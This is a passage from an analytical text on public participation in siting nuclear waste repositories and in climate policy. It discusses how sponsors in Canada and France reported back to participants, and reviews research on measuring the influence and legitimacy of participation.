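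Neighbours of a repository can have a similar intermediate position, with seats on the partnership, money for their own experts, and an agreement on roads and public services, even if only the hosts can refuse. The sponsor should publish its rule for who belongs in each group before it asks for volunteers. If it waits until it knows who is likely to agree, people will suspect that it drew the boundary to include the people likely to agree.

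## Reporting back to participants

Hosts, neighbours and people chosen by lottery all eventually want to know how their contributions were used. A sponsor can give them a record of what people said, a statement of the decision, or a reasoned answer to each proposal. Only a reasoned answer lets participants check the decision.

In 2020 the French Citizens' Convention on Climate, a group of 150 people chosen by lottery, gave the government 149 proposals for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. One was for public messages encouraging people to consume less. Members could see that this proposal was missing from the government's climate bill, but they could not learn why from the bill alone. *Tableau du Groupe d'appui* (Martin and Geoffron, 2021) reports the government's reasons, which were that the Convention had not specified the products precisely enough and that businesses would address the matter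 through voluntary commitments. Members who know these reasons can respond by naming the products or asking what happens if the businesses do nothing.

Participants need a record of their proposals and a formal decision, as well as the sponsor's reasons. The sponsor can leave out proposals it would rather not answer if there is no record of them, and its reasons don't commit it to anything without a formal decision.

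### Canada's drafts for comment

Canada's NWMO reported back by publishing its thinking in two discussion documents and then in a draft recommendation in 2005. It asked whether its approach met the values that Canadians had called important, and what it should adjust. It took comments on the draft until 31 August and planned to make its final recommendation that November, so people could see how the NWMO had understood their views while they could still object.

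Reporting back worked fairly well for demands that the NWMO could meet. People had asked for flexibility, the draft proposed a repository built in phases, and participants in an online forum that summer generally liked the phased approach.

Reporting back worked badly for the demand that Canada discuss the future of nuclear power as part of deciding what to do with the waste. Royal Roads University's *E-Dialogue on the Draft Study Report* (2005) traces this demand from the start of the study to the draft. The university ran three online dialogues for the NWMO, and the panellists agreed that the waste issue could not be separated from the costs and benefits of nuclear energy. When the university held the forum on the draft, participants made the same demand again, perhaps more strongly than any other. Some suspected that the waste plan was a "Trojan horse" for building more reactors. Others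 feared that the cost of deep burial would destroy the industry.

The forum was small and took place during the summer holidays. Only 25 people downloaded the draft from its site, and some readers told the organisers they hadn't posted anything because others seemed to know more. But people had made the same complaint at least as early as the Seaborn panel's hearings.

The NWMO could neither accept nor refuse the demand, which fell outside its mandate because the government had separated waste from energy policy. Royal Roads recommended explaining this clearly when the final report came out. That was sensible, but while the NWMO could explain why it was unable to act, it could not explain why the government was unwilling to. To answer the demand properly, the NWMO would have had to send it to a minister and publish the reply, or report that none had come.

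### France's duty to reply

French law gives the developer of a large project a limited time after a public debate to say what it will do. In 2013, one such debate covered Cigéo, a repository that the waste agency Andra wants to build 500 metres under the border between Meuse and Haute-Marne. It lasted from May to December, although the organisers could not hold public meetings. France's independent commission for public debate (CNDP) published the official record, *Bilan du débat public*, on 12 February 2014. Andra's board adopted its reply on 5 May, about twelve weeks later.

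Andra (2014) went through the debate theme by theme, noting what people had said and then giving the board's response. The board's choice of verb is a good guide to how much changed, since "decides" usually introduces something new and "recalls" restates an existing position. The public wanted the waste to arrive by rail, with a direct line to the site, and the board decided to connect the site to the national rail network. The public also wanted more information about costs. The board recalled that it had already published more than developers usually do, but promised an updated estimate.

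The biggest change was to the timetable, which some people had called much too tight. CNDP had suggested that a pilot phase would be a significant advance, and Andra decided to start with one to test whether it could retrieve waste packages and seal tunnels before moving to normal operation. Andra also proposed a master plan for running the repository, drawn up with the public and other interested groups, and postponed its licence application from 2015 to the end of 2017. Parliament wrote the pilot phase and the master plan into law in 2016, according to *Rapport final de la concertation continue* by Campagne and Morand (2026), the latest neutral observers ("guarantors") appointed by CNDP to watch over the Cigéo consultation.

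Andra's reply was much weaker on whether to build Cigéo at all. Some people had questioned the need for it and raised how the authorities had handled an earlier debate in 2005–06. Andra's board noted both points, cited the 2006 law that had chosen deep disposal, and decided to continue. Citing the law explained little to anyone who thought Parliament had ignored the earlier debate when passing it. Andra could not change the law, so it would have been more honest to say that the question was outside its mandate and that people should take it to Parliament.

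Andra seems not to have kept at least one of its promises. In 2014 it reported that the companies producing the waste had agreed to draw up a transport plan before it applied for a licence. Andra applied in January 2023. As far as Campagne and Morand know, nobody has produced the plan, although people keep asking about transport. Campagne and Morand could notice this because the 2014 reply was specific and checking it was part of their job.

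### The Citizens' Convention marks the government

According to Terra Nova (2020), President Macron had promised to submit the Convention's most fully developed proposals "without filter" to a referendum, a parliamentary vote or direct regulation. In June 2020 he made a weaker commitment, saying he was ready to open an unfiltered "discussion" on 146 of the 149 proposals, as an opposition MP put it in the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de la convention citoyenne pour le climat*.

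The Convention held its last meeting by video in late February 2021, and about 120 of its members marked the government's response. Natura Sciences reports an overall mark of 3.3 out of 10 for how far the government had taken up their proposals. Marks for separate themes ranged from 3.4 for housing to 4.1 for governance, and the highest mark for any single measure was 6.1. The overall mark was lower than the mark for any theme, so members seem to have judged the response as a whole more harshly than its parts.

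The marks measure uptake imperfectly, because members who were told "without filter" will mark a diluted proposal lower than members who were promised only a hearing. The marks also came late, when members could hope for amendments at most. The Assemblée nationale's *Audition de membres de la Convention citoyenne pour le climat* (2021) records that a parliamentary committee set up to examine the climate bill heard some of the members on 17 February, nine days before their last session began.

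To help participants judge the government's responses, Martin and Geoffron, two experts from the Convention's support group, sorted the responses into categories, including "implemented", "partly implemented", "very partly implemented", "replaced by something else", "taken to European level" and "not implemented". Their explanations are more useful than the labels. For example, the Convention had wanted to ban advertising leaflets from letterboxes, and the bill offered a three-year trial of an opt-in system in areas that volunteered. Martin and Geoffron labelled this "implemented". They gave the same label to a carbon score on products, although the government had moved its start from 2024 to five years after the end of the trials.

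The government judged its own record more favourably. *Récapitulatif des 12 mesures de la Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat*, by the campaign group Réseau Action Climat, lists twelve measures that the government counted as partly or fully implemented but that the group could not find in the 2021 budget bill. One was a proposal to develop compostable packaging, for which the government cited €80 million to help councils deal with organic waste. The Convention had wanted to help plastics factories convert to new materials. Campaigners have an interest in finding gaps like this, but Martin and Geoffron found the same one.

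### A table of replies

A sponsor can avoid some of these arguments by deciding before the consultation starts which categories it will use and what it must write under each. Five categories are enough for most purposes.

| Outcome | What the reply must include |
|---|---|
| Adopted | The wording of the decision, who will carry it out and by when |
| Adopted in part | The proposal and the decision side by side, with a reason for each difference |
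| Refused with reasons | The reason, and what evidence would change the answer |
| Deferred to a named gate | Which gate, who decides there, and the latest date for a reply |
| Outside the mandate | Who does have the power, when the sponsor passed the proposal on, and what came back |

The table has no category for proposals that the government replaced with something else, because a replacement can hide a refusal. For example, the Convention wanted to ban advertising for discounts and sales. The government rejected the ban, citing household budgets, and offered European rules against fake discounts instead. These rules may be good, but they don't reduce the number of advertisements, so the proposal belongs under "refused".

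Two real demands from France show what finished entries might look like.

| | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Shops should sell 35% of goods loose by 2025 and 50% by 2030 | Say in advance which results would stop Cigéo |
| Who made it | Citizens' Convention, proposal C3.1 | Participants in the Cigéo consultations |
| Outcome | Adopted in part | Deferred to a named gate |
| Decision | 20% by 2030, in shops larger than 400 m² | The national radioactive waste plan for 2027–2031 will set the criteria |
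| Reason | 20% is already about four times the current level, and legal advisers thought the Convention's dates unrealistic | The commission advising on the plan is still finalising its opinion |
| Where to check | Article 11 of the climate bill | The published plan; if the criteria are missing, the ministry explains why within three months |

The first entry gives a member of the Convention enough detail to respond. If 20 per cent is four times the current level, shops were selling about 5 per cent of goods loose, and the Convention had asked for ten times that, or 50 per cent. The member may accept that the dates were unrealistic but still ask for 50 per cent by 2040.

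The second entry, whose three-month deadline is invented for the example, is stricter than anything France has promised. Campagne and Morand say that more detail on the pilot phase should come in the next national plan "or plans", which doesn't commit to a particular plan. Without a rule like the one in the example, a sponsor can defer an awkward question from one gate to the next until it is forgotten.

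### Who replies, and how soon

The decision-maker should write the reasons, because nobody else can be sure what they were. But somebody independent should choose the label for the response, since few organisations will call their own response "very partial".

Andra drew up its own table to show how it had kept the promises it made after a consultation in 2021–22. More than half of the entries on completed promises list the publication of the master plan, alone or with other documents, as the action taken. One promise was to separate the findings that could end the project from those that would only suggest improvements. For this promise, the table lists a consultation, a report and the master plan. Campagne and Morand accept that Andra made progress on its promises, but say that part of the public still finds this distinction unclear. Quoting the answer in the table, or at least giving its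 page number, would have helped.

Andra took about twelve weeks to reply in 2014. After the 2021–22 consultation, it took about seven months to publish a report that set out the public's views by theme and then Andra's own commitments. Seven months is slow but tolerable if people know when to expect the reply. Campagne and Morand found that not knowing when answers would come bothered some members of the public as much as getting no answer, which is another reason to put a reply date in the mandate.

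### Meeting again

A written reply can be based on a misunderstanding of the proposal, and participants are the most likely to notice. After the 2025–26 debate on France's national waste plan, the CNDP held a public meeting to report back (CNDP, 2026). The debate team presented the public's requests and its own recommendations, participants then had time to respond, and the ministry spoke last. This order let people correct the summary before the ministry answered it. Leaving time for questions after the ministry spoke would have been better still.

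Reporting back can be easier with small groups. In 2023 about twenty people living near Cigéo made recommendations on the building works, which they feared would bring noise, dust and traffic. They met again in April 2024 to go through what Andra had done with each recommendation, and some of their concerns went into the contractors' specifications.

In a series of technical meetings on Cigéo, members of the public and associations asked what would happen if the repository were abandoned while still operating and collapsed before it was sealed. Andra's licence application did not specifically cover this case. The safety authority's experts modelled it and presented the results to the people who had asked. The authority then made a recommendation, and Andra made a commitment in response.

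Andra organised a citizens' conference in 2021 and brought its members back in December 2023 to hear what it had done with their opinion. In April 2024 CNDP asked Andra to include them in the next phase too (CNDP, 2024). Campagne and Morand's list of that year's meetings includes sessions for students, an ethics committee and two nuclear industry associations, but none for the citizens' conference. Its members could have gone to the closing public meeting.

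The guarantors had also expected a meeting in April or May 2026 to review the results of the whole consultation. In March the government brought forward the formal public inquiry on Cigéo from September to 18 May, and the meeting never took place. Reporting back is easy to drop when a timetable gets tight, because no later step depends on it. A sponsor can prevent this by requiring the meeting to take place before the next stage can begin.

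### When the participants have changed

In 2014 Andra expected to open Cigéo in 2025, starting with a pilot phase. The first radioactive packages are now due in 2050, and closure in about 2170. By 2050, someone who was 40 during the debate will be 77, and most of the officials who wrote the replies will have retired.

Later participants can use an old reply only if they know what it assumed. In 2014 Andra's design for Cigéo excluded spent fuel, which France reprocesses, but Andra said the design could adapt if energy policy changed. France has since turned to building new reactors and running its old ones for longer, and people are again asking what Cigéo will have to hold. The old reply may still be right, but somebody needs to check it against the new policy. A workable rule is that anyone can reopen a reply by showing that one of its assumptions has changed. Otherwise the reply stands,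 so each new group doesn't have to start again.

French law has a rougher version of this rule. If more than ten years have passed since the record of a public debate, CNDP has to consider whether the circumstances behind the project have changed substantially. In November 2025 it decided that the circumstances behind Cigéo had not, so there was no new round of participation before the inquiry. But under this rule CNDP checks whether the project is still the same, and the reasons given for a project can go out of date even if the project hasn't changed.

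Somebody also has to maintain the archive. The guarantors have changed several times since 2017. Two of them compiled the public's questions from 2013 to 2022, and Campagne and Morand's report extends the list to 2026, so newcomers can see what people have already asked. The archive's table of past decisions and consultations went online in 2024, but nobody has updated it since. CNDP has drafted a specification for preserving the memory of the debates, but nobody is responsible for the project. The guarantors want the project to cover disagreements as well as consensus.

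### Is a reasoned refusal better than silence?

Detailed replies take a lot of work, and the French cases give some reason to doubt that they win any trust. Members of the Convention received reasons for many of the refusals and still gave the government 3.3 out of 10. Andra and its partners held 67 meetings for Cigéo between 2018 and 2026, with nearly 2,600 participants. Yet the local associations opposed to the project have stopped taking part, and other people say that nobody really took their views into account.

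But neither case compares a reasoned refusal with silence. All the Convention's members received the same government response, so their marks don't separate their views of the decisions from their views of the explanations. They might have been angrier if the government had given no reasons. Or a poor reason might have annoyed them more than silence, because it showed that somebody had read the proposal and not taken it seriously.

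A sponsor could cheaply test whether explaining its decisions affects participants' trust and their willingness to take part again. It could send every participant the decisions on the same day, but include the reasons for only half of them, chosen at random. A week later it could ask everyone how far they trust the process and whether they would take part again, and then send the reasons to the rest. The analysis should compare participants whose proposals were rejected, because those who got what they wanted have less need of an explanation.

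Even if giving reasons did not increase trust, it would still let people find mistakes in the decision. Participants can wait a long time for those reasons. In May 2021 the MP Paula Forteza put a citizen's question to the environment minister about the promise to take up the Convention's proposals "without filter" (Forteza, 2021, *Reprise « sans filtre » des propositions de la CCC*). She renewed the question in January 2022, but it lapsed without an answer that June, when her term ended.

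### Signs of failure

A summary that doesn't show who said what is a bad sign. ASNR (2025), the French safety authority, summarised the comments on its draft opinion about Cigéo by saying that "some contributors" thought the safety case too weak to authorise the repository, while "other contributors" were in favour. Readers can't tell whether "some" means two people or ten, and contributors can't be sure that their own point was included. There were only fifteen written contributions, so ASNR could easily have numbered them and cited the numbers. Numbers also protect people who don't want their names published.

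A report can also fall short by saying "we heard you" without connecting it to a decision. The NWMO's second discussion document began by describing what it had "consistently" heard from Canadians. That was reasonable in 2004, because people could check the draft recommendation due the next year against that description. In a final report, the same sentence would be of little use. A quick test is to cross out every sentence about listening and see whether any commitments are lost.

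Finally, participants have reason to be wary of a reply from the sponsor's press office. After the Cigéo debate, Andra (2014) issued a two-page press release announcing "four new developments". This was fine because Andra's board had already adopted an eleven-page decision that also showed where Andra had only restated its position. If the press release had been the only reply, people would have heard mainly about the changes. A press officer can explain a decision clearly but can't commit the organisation to it, so participants may want to ask who signed the reply and whether that person had the power to decide differently.

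## Judging whether participation changed the decision

Even if a decision-maker replies honestly to every public proposal, the replies show only which proposals were adopted, not which of those would have been adopted anyway.

### One hundred proposals

In an invented example, residents near a planned waste store make 100 proposals, and 60 of them appear in the final decision. The sponsor had already included 45 of those 60 in a plan it wrote before the first meeting, but it announces that it accepted 60 per cent of the proposals, a measure called uptake.

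| | Already planned | Not planned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the decision | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Left out | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

The sponsor had already planned to carry out 45 of the residents' 100 proposals. The evaluator leaves these out, because they can't count as influence, and counting them as failures would be unfair when the residents had nothing to change. The sponsor adopted 15 of the other 55, so if its plan was firm, the residents' influence is at most 27 per cent.

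The residents' influence may be lower, because other people also press for changes. If the safety regulator would have insisted on 6 of the 15 anyway, those drop out as well, leaving the residents with 9 out of 49, or 18 per cent. Their influence may also be higher, because sponsors don't always keep to their plans. If the sponsor would have cut 10 of its 45 planned measures to save money but residents asked for them, the residents kept those 10 in the plan, and their influence could be as high as 25 out of 65, or 38 per cent. An evaluator who can't settle such questions should publish the range.

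Every proposal counts equally in all these percentages, though one of the 15 might move the access road away from a school and another might improve the sign at the gate. People learn more from a list of the 15 than from the percentage.

### Influence without a proposal

Counting proposals can also understate the public's influence, because some of the largest effects happen before anyone proposes anything. An agency that expects an angry public meeting may drop its worst site before it publishes its list of candidate sites. The count will miss this change, because nobody outside the agency knew the site was being considered.

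Something similar happened in public in Sweden, where the waste company SKB lost two local votes, which helped steer it towards municipalities with nuclear facilities and their neighbours. A count of the proposals later made in Östhammar, where SKB ended up, would leave out this shift, the most important effect Swedish voters had on the programme.

Participation can also change which options decision-makers consider. Canada compared three methods of managing its nuclear waste because of earlier public hearings, but an evaluator who looked only at the later study would miss that effect.

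Staged consultation makes the problem worse because each stage after the first begins with a plan that earlier stages have changed. If the evaluator of the third stage compares the result only with the plan at the start of that stage, everything people won in the first two stages counts as "already planned". The sponsor should therefore keep the original plan, and the evaluator should compare the result with both plans.

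### Building the comparison

An evaluator has to estimate what the decision-maker would have done without participation. The best starting point is a plan dated before the process began. A sponsor can deposit one with an independent body before the first meeting, stating which option it prefers, which others it is still considering, and which issues it hasn't thought about yet.

Politicians sometimes supply such a record by accident, as Moon Jae-in did with his campaign pledge on Shin-Gori 5 and 6. (Even this isn't conclusive. A president who hands over a decision may already be having doubts about it.)

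Sponsors can manipulate a plan written for an evaluator by leaving out measures they already intend to adopt, then presenting them later as concessions. Budgets, drafts and contracts with engineers are harder to manipulate because officials write them for other purposes. If a sponsor paid for the design of a noise barrier in March, it can't credibly claim that it added the barrier because residents asked for one in June.

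#### Asking the officials

Officials often know what they would have done without public participation, but they have reasons to misremember it. Someone who spent two years running a consultation would like it to have mattered, while someone who resented it might say it changed nothing. Interviewing them before and after the process helps, as does asking about specific changes, such as why a paragraph in the May draft was removed by July.

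The evaluator also needs to talk to people outside the administration. *Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2018) traced what Spanish local governments did with citizens' proposals. It used 162 interviews with officials, participants, politicians from both sides and other informants, and excluded proposals on which important informants seriously contradicted each other.

#### Following the documents

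An evaluator can also trace an idea through dated drafts to find where it first appeared. One of the best-documented cases is Andra's commitment on the risk that Cigéo will be abandoned before it is sealed, which began with questions from the public at technical meetings. The evidence is weaker for the Swiss safety panel's proposal to move the repackaging plant out of the region, because others also wanted it moved.

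Turunen and Huttunen (2025), in *Illusion of influence?*, examine three Finnish climate policies that ministries prepared between 2019 and 2022. The government put a lot of effort into participation. It ran surveys, a tour of libraries and a citizens' council, negotiated with the Sámi Parliament, and held a hearing for the protest group Extinction Rebellion. Turunen and Huttunen interviewed the eight officials most involved and read 29 documents, including summaries of the hearings and the final policies. They conclude that participants still had little power over the decisions.

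A researcher can compare a hearing's summary with the final policy to see whether a point raised at the hearing appears in the policy. The comparison doesn't show whether the ministry would have written the same thing without the hearing. The eight officials might know, but they gave their interviews in 2023, after the policies were finished.

#### Finding similar cases

Ideally, an evaluator would compare the decision with similar ones made with less or no participation. *The Effects of Public Participation*, from the US National Academies, describes a few attempts. One set of studies compared 20 American estuaries in a federal programme of participatory planning with 10 outside it. People involved in the 20 rated their policies higher and reported more trust and fairness, but they scored lower on a measure of actual co-operation.

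One possible explanation is that the estuaries that joined the programme already had harder problems. Such differences are difficult to rule out in this kind of comparison, and they can also make participation look more effective than it is, for instance if well-run agencies are more willing to consult. The comparison is even harder for nuclear repositories, because there are few of them and any country that avoided consulting people would differ from Sweden or Canada in many other ways.

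### Which proposals do governments adopt?

Challies, Newig and colleagues point out that researchers have paid little attention to whether the results of participation inform policy and get carried out. This makes the Spanish study by Font and colleagues particularly useful. They took a stratified random sample of participatory processes that had run between 2007 and 2011 in Andalusia, Catalonia and Madrid. The final sample had 39 processes in 25 municipalities, and they sampled up to 20 proposals from each process, 611 in all. In 2014 they checked what had happened to those proposals.

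Of the 555 proposals with reliable information, councils had carried out 36 per cent in full, changed or only partly carried out about 32 per cent, and not carried out about 32 per cent. Formal acceptance alone didn't count as carrying out a proposal, because officials sometimes accept a proposal and then do nothing.

A statistical model then estimated how the chance of full implementation varied with the proposal and the process.

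| | Chance if yes | Chance if no |
|---|---|---|
| Both the governing politicians and the officials responsible strongly supported it | 46% | 17% |
| It cost little (compared with a high cost) | 49% | 24% |
| Outside money was available | 49% | 31% |
| It fitted existing policy | 42% | 26% |
| It came from participatory budgeting | 51% | 30% |
| The process had facilitators, outside consultants and good information (compared with none of these) | 45% | 24% |

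In participatory budgeting, residents decide how to spend a sum that the council has normally already set aside, and some often monitor the work afterwards. This probably helps explain why councils carried out more of these proposals. A town's size, wealth and experience of participation made no detectable difference, though a modest effect could easily be missed in a sample of 25 towns.

Font and colleagues call the pattern cherry-picking. Councils mostly accepted cheap proposals that they already liked, and would probably have carried out many of them without the participation. If so, the 36 per cent measures uptake, and participation had a good deal less influence than that figure suggests. Proposals that broke with existing policy, such as a new regulation on noise, are a better test of influence, and councils had about a 26 per cent chance of carrying these out in full.

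But officials may have supported a proposal because residents persuaded them, which would be influence rather than cherry-picking. The researchers also gathered their information years after the event, when people may have wrongly remembered supporting whatever went ahead. Preferring cheap proposals isn't necessarily cynical either, since a council that can afford only one of two equally good ideas ought to choose the cheaper one.

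Font and colleagues say that the councils carried out some proposals against their own expressed interests, citing the 17 per cent in the first row of the table. This claim is slightly overstated, because the category covers every proposal that did not have complete support from both politicians and officials, including some that one side strongly favoured.

### Which kinds of participation do better?

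Beierle and Cayford (2001), in *Evaluating Dispute Resolution as an Approach to Public Participation*, studied whole participation processes rather than single proposals. They screened more than 1,800 case studies of public involvement in American environmental decisions since 1970 and kept 239. Researchers read each case study and coded more than 100 features. They also scored how well the process had met each of five goals, leaving out cases that lacked decent evidence on that goal.

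| Goal | Share of cases scoring high |
|---|---|
| Educating participants | 77% |
| Improving the quality of the decision | 68% |
| Resolving conflict | 61% |
| Incorporating public values into the decision | 58% |
| Building trust in institutions | 45% |

Beierle and Cayford conclude in *Democracy in Practice*, a later book on the same cases, that participation has improved environmental policy. The scores are encouraging but can't establish this alone, because the sample of 239 includes only cases with participation and so can't show what agencies would have done without it. The score for public values has the same weakness as uptake, since a decision may reflect the public's values because the agency already shared them.

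The sample is better for comparing kinds of participation. According to the National Academies, fewer than a quarter of the processes built around public meetings and hearings were highly successful overall, compared with more than 90 per cent of negotiations and mediations. A sponsor might conclude that it should replace public meetings with mediation among a dozen representatives.

Beierle and Cayford measured success among the people who took part. This could overstate the success of small groups, which can agree more easily if they leave out awkward people or subjects. Groups had done this in 36 per cent of the 73 cases in which negotiation or another consensus process resolved a conflict. The people in these small groups were also less like the general public than those in other processes, and less likely to consult anyone outside.

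In one negotiation, the US Environmental Protection Agency brought together businesses, environmental groups and regulators to write rules on cleaner petrol. Their agreement was arguably cheaper and more satisfactory than what the agency would have produced on its own. But nobody had consulted the drivers who would have to pay for it, and they were furious at a hearing in Milwaukee. So the agreement was in trouble even though the participants had greatly influenced the decision.

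#### More participation compared with less

A larger database of 307 published cases from 22 Western democracies, with varying amounts of participation, partly provides the missing comparison. In *Learning in participatory environmental governance*, Newig, Jager and colleagues (2019) used it to test the popular idea that participation should lead to better decisions because people learn from each other.

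The researchers distinguished between deliberation, the knowledge and skills that participants gained, and the use of new knowledge in the decision. Where people deliberated more, they tended to learn more, and the decision tended to draw on more of what they knew. But after controlling for the features of the process and its context, the researchers found that none of the three had a significant effect on how strongly the decision protected the environment.

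This counts somewhat against the substantive argument for participation, that it improves decisions by adding knowledge, but doesn't refute it. A decision can become cheaper or fairer without becoming better for the environment, and some of the new knowledge may have shown that a strict rule was unnecessary.

In a later analysis of 305 cases, published in 2023, the same team examined whether stronger environmental provisions went with how intensively people communicated, how far they could shape the decision, and how well the process represented different groups. All three mattered to some extent, but the power to shape the decision was the most consistent predictor. The team also controlled statistically for the lead agency's initial goals. This serves the same purpose as setting aside the 45 planned proposals, but it depends on how well the original case studies recorded those goals.

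It also found that more intensive communication predicted stronger protection for nature, but not for human health, which is usually the main worry about a waste site. The participants' own attitudes to the environment also strongly predicted how protective the decisions were. A sponsor that gives people more power therefore can't assume that the decisions will be more protective, because they will depend on whom it invites.

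### Are the samples biased?

These comparisons may draw on unrepresentative cases. Academics are more likely to write up a process that interests them, and those who study participation tend to like it. An agency may also choose negotiation for disputes that were already close to a settlement, which would make negotiation look more effective than it is. Even a large correlation across 300 such cases could be misleading.

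Beierle and Cayford tested their sample for bias and found that it leaned towards successful cases, but they say this changed none of their main conclusions. They also threw out their least certain scores and had researchers code some of the same cases independently. They required agreement two thirds of the time, which is accepted practice in this kind of research but leaves a lot of room for judgment.

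Font and colleagues had less of this problem because they drew their sample from a list of processes rather than from published studies, and about 81 per cent of the eligible cases they approached took part. They acknowledge that the worst-run processes probably left no records and so were missing from the list. The true rate of implementation is therefore probably somewhat lower than they found.

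The National Academies accept that there may be a bias in favour of participation, but argue that it should affect detailed findings less, since someone who likes participation in general has no special reason to prefer one format over another. They add that the literature reports many disappointing results and that different methods lead to fairly similar conclusions.

The point about detailed findings is a good one, but it supports the results on power and participatory budgeting better than it supports any overall verdict. The other replies are weaker. Published failures show that researchers are willing to report some failures, but not that they report all of them. Agreement between methods is reassuring only if the methods have different faults, and much of this research relies on asking participants what they thought. People who enjoyed a process may rate everything about it highly,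 including things they know little about.

### Better decisions, or better ratings?

Judgments about whether participation improved the quality of a decision depend heavily on participants' ratings. One study compared eight regulations that the Environmental Protection Agency had negotiated with interested parties and six that it had written in the conventional way. The 152 people interviewed rated the negotiated regulations higher on 13 of 15 points, including the quality of the scientific analysis and the ability to survive a legal challenge. Yet the negotiated regulations ended up in court just as often as the others, so participants had been too optimistic on the one point that outsiders could check against events.

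The National Academies found no sign that participation must make decisions less competent in order to make them more popular, a trade-off critics often fear. In Beierle and Cayford's 239 cases, processes that succeeded on one of the five goals tended to succeed on the others, with a typical correlation of about 0.46. Good processes may do well on all five goals. But the scores came from published accounts, and an author who admired a process might have described every part of it favourably, which would produce the same pattern.

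Experiments avoid some of these problems. In one, researchers asked people how much they would pay to plant trees that would offset carbon emissions, and randomly assigned them to answer a survey alone or to discuss the question in a small group first. Those who discussed it considered more issues and relied less on their existing attitudes, but the average amount they were willing to pay didn't change. Although the discussion improved their thinking by most definitions, it would not have changed the decision of a government that set its budget by the average.

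Sponsors should be cautious about evidence from mini-publics. Studies of deliberative polls, some of them with control groups, show that participants learn facts and change their opinions, but not that a ministry acted differently as a result. The size of the opinion change doesn't indicate how much a group influenced the decision, because a group that keeps its original view can still persuade a minister.

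### Delay and cost

Beierle and Cayford's five goals did not include speed or low cost, and Font and colleagues recorded the cost of carrying out each proposal but not of the participation process that produced it. Both studies therefore do little to show sponsors whether participation pays for itself.

In the United States, the negotiated regulations led to as many lawsuits as the conventional ones. This is evidence, at least for that country, against the usual argument that consultation takes time at the start but saves it later because fewer people sue. A small consultation can also be followed by delay. Near Rochester, New York, 11 people selected by the state reached consensus on how to control the local deer. Opponents then got a court order that held up the plan, and somebody left fake pipe bombs at two households that supported it.

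Judging whether participation caused delay, like judging its influence, requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. Canada settled on a method seven years later than the Seaborn panel had estimated, but deciding without consultation isn't necessarily quicker, as the French moratorium of 1990 showed. A fair estimate would run from the first announcement to a decision that survives the courts and the next election, and would count both false starts and the months that volunteers spend in meetings.

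People who had negotiated a regulation rated its expected cost to their organisation higher than people who had been through the conventional process did. They still preferred negotiation, mostly because they believed it produced a better rule.

### Hazards that last for centuries

Very little of this evidence concerns hazards that last for centuries. The Spanish proposals included a walking trail, a business incubator and repairs to a castle. The American cases involved subjects such as wood-burning stoves and oyster harvesting, but also advisory committees on cleaning up nuclear weapons sites.

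Those clean-up sites are the closest match. A review for the National Academies drew on six years of observations and surveys at eight of them. The two sites whose advisory boards held two-day meetings and had both executive and technical committees scored highly on every measure. Four with the same committees but only three or four hours of meetings a month scored slightly above average, and the two that had neither scored lowest. This is useful evidence that a board needs time to deal with a complicated hazard. But the scores were largely impressions of how well the process had worked, and eight sites are too few to separate the effect of longer meetings from other differences between them. It was also too early to tell whether the waste would stay contained.

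The methods also favour short projects. Font and colleagues checked results three to seven years after each process, which is a reasonable period for a project like a walking trail. They suspect that some long-term plans would have done better with another check ten years later. Canada still had no repository site seven years after the NWMO recommended keeping the repository's tunnels open for monitoring, so that proposal would have counted as never implemented under the Spanish study's rules.

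For a repository, an evaluator has to look for influence in results that can be checked within a few years, such as licence conditions, research an agency agrees to fund, or a council's legal power to refuse. These can be reversed, as when Swiss cantons lost their veto, so the evaluator or a successor needs to check again at each decision stage which are still in place.

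## Judging whether participation made the decision legitimate

Participation can change a decision substantially without making people more willing to accept it, and people sometimes accept decisions they didn't influence. In Providence, for instance, residents endorsed the unequal playground plan without understanding the official's explanation of it. Evaluators therefore have to measure legitimacy separately from influence.

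A survey can measure whether people accept a decision as rightfully made. Judging whether the decision deserves their acceptance requires examining the process through its invitations, briefings, drafts and replies. People accepted the Providence plan even though it did not deserve their acceptance. People can also reject the result of an open and careful process because they wanted something else.

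Political scientists usually distinguish three sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from who had a say in the decision. Process legitimacy comes from how the decision was made, including whether the rules were clear and the officials impartial. Output legitimacy comes from the results, such as whether a waste repository keeps its contents contained. A repository's results come too late to help people judge the decision when it is made, so they have to rely mostly on the first two sources.

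### Participants, the public and the losers

Participants are the easiest group to survey because the sponsor already has their addresses. They saw the process firsthand, but they volunteered for it, so their views are a poor guide to what anyone else thinks. Most of the public knows a consultation only from a headline or a leaflet, and people who have never heard of a citizens' jury can't find a decision more legitimate because of it, however well the jury worked.

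Acceptance by the people who lost, known as "losers' consent", matters most, because the winners would probably have accepted the decision anyway. The losers may be participants, like the South Koreans who voted to cancel the two reactors, or members of the public who wanted the same thing. The evaluator has to ask people what they want before the decision, because some will change their minds afterwards and may not remember their earlier view.

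### Does a fair process win over the losers?

Many supporters of participation think it can make a decision legitimate. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, say that the losing side's consent depends more on whether people think the process was fair than on the outcome. Krütli (2015), summarising several studies of the Swiss search for a repository, concluded that people cared more about procedure than about how the burden was distributed. Clear rules, transparency and meaningful information mattered more to them than having a voice or the power to decide. But Krütli also said that a fair procedure is necessary for acceptance and does not guarantee it.

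*Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson et al., 2019) presents the most thorough case against this view. It reports 27 experimental comparisons from Sweden, some of which share participants. Fifteen compared a direct vote with a decision by elected representatives or expert officials. The rest varied how people decided, for instance whether they could discuss the proposal first. Most participants were high school students. Some read about an imaginary decision, such as a ban on religious symbols in schools. Others took part in a real one, in which their class received about $290 and either gave it to Doctors Without Borders or kept it for a party.

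The researchers asked everyone which outcome they wanted, and later how willing they were to accept and comply with the decision. On a scale from 0 to 1, getting the preferred outcome raised acceptance by between 0.11 and 0.53. The procedure changed it by between −0.04 and 0.18. The simple averages are 0.33 for the outcome and 0.04 for the procedure, or about two points and a quarter of a point on the original seven-point scale. The outcome had a detectable effect in all 27 comparisons, and the procedure in seven. (Esaiasson and colleagues describe the outcome's effect as about twice as strong, which is closer to the smallest gaps in their table than to the typical one.)

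One of these experiments is fairly close to an ordinary consultation. Experts made the decision, but the researchers let some of the students discuss it beforehand. Those students rated the process 0.17 fairer, but their acceptance rose by only 0.015, which could easily be chance.

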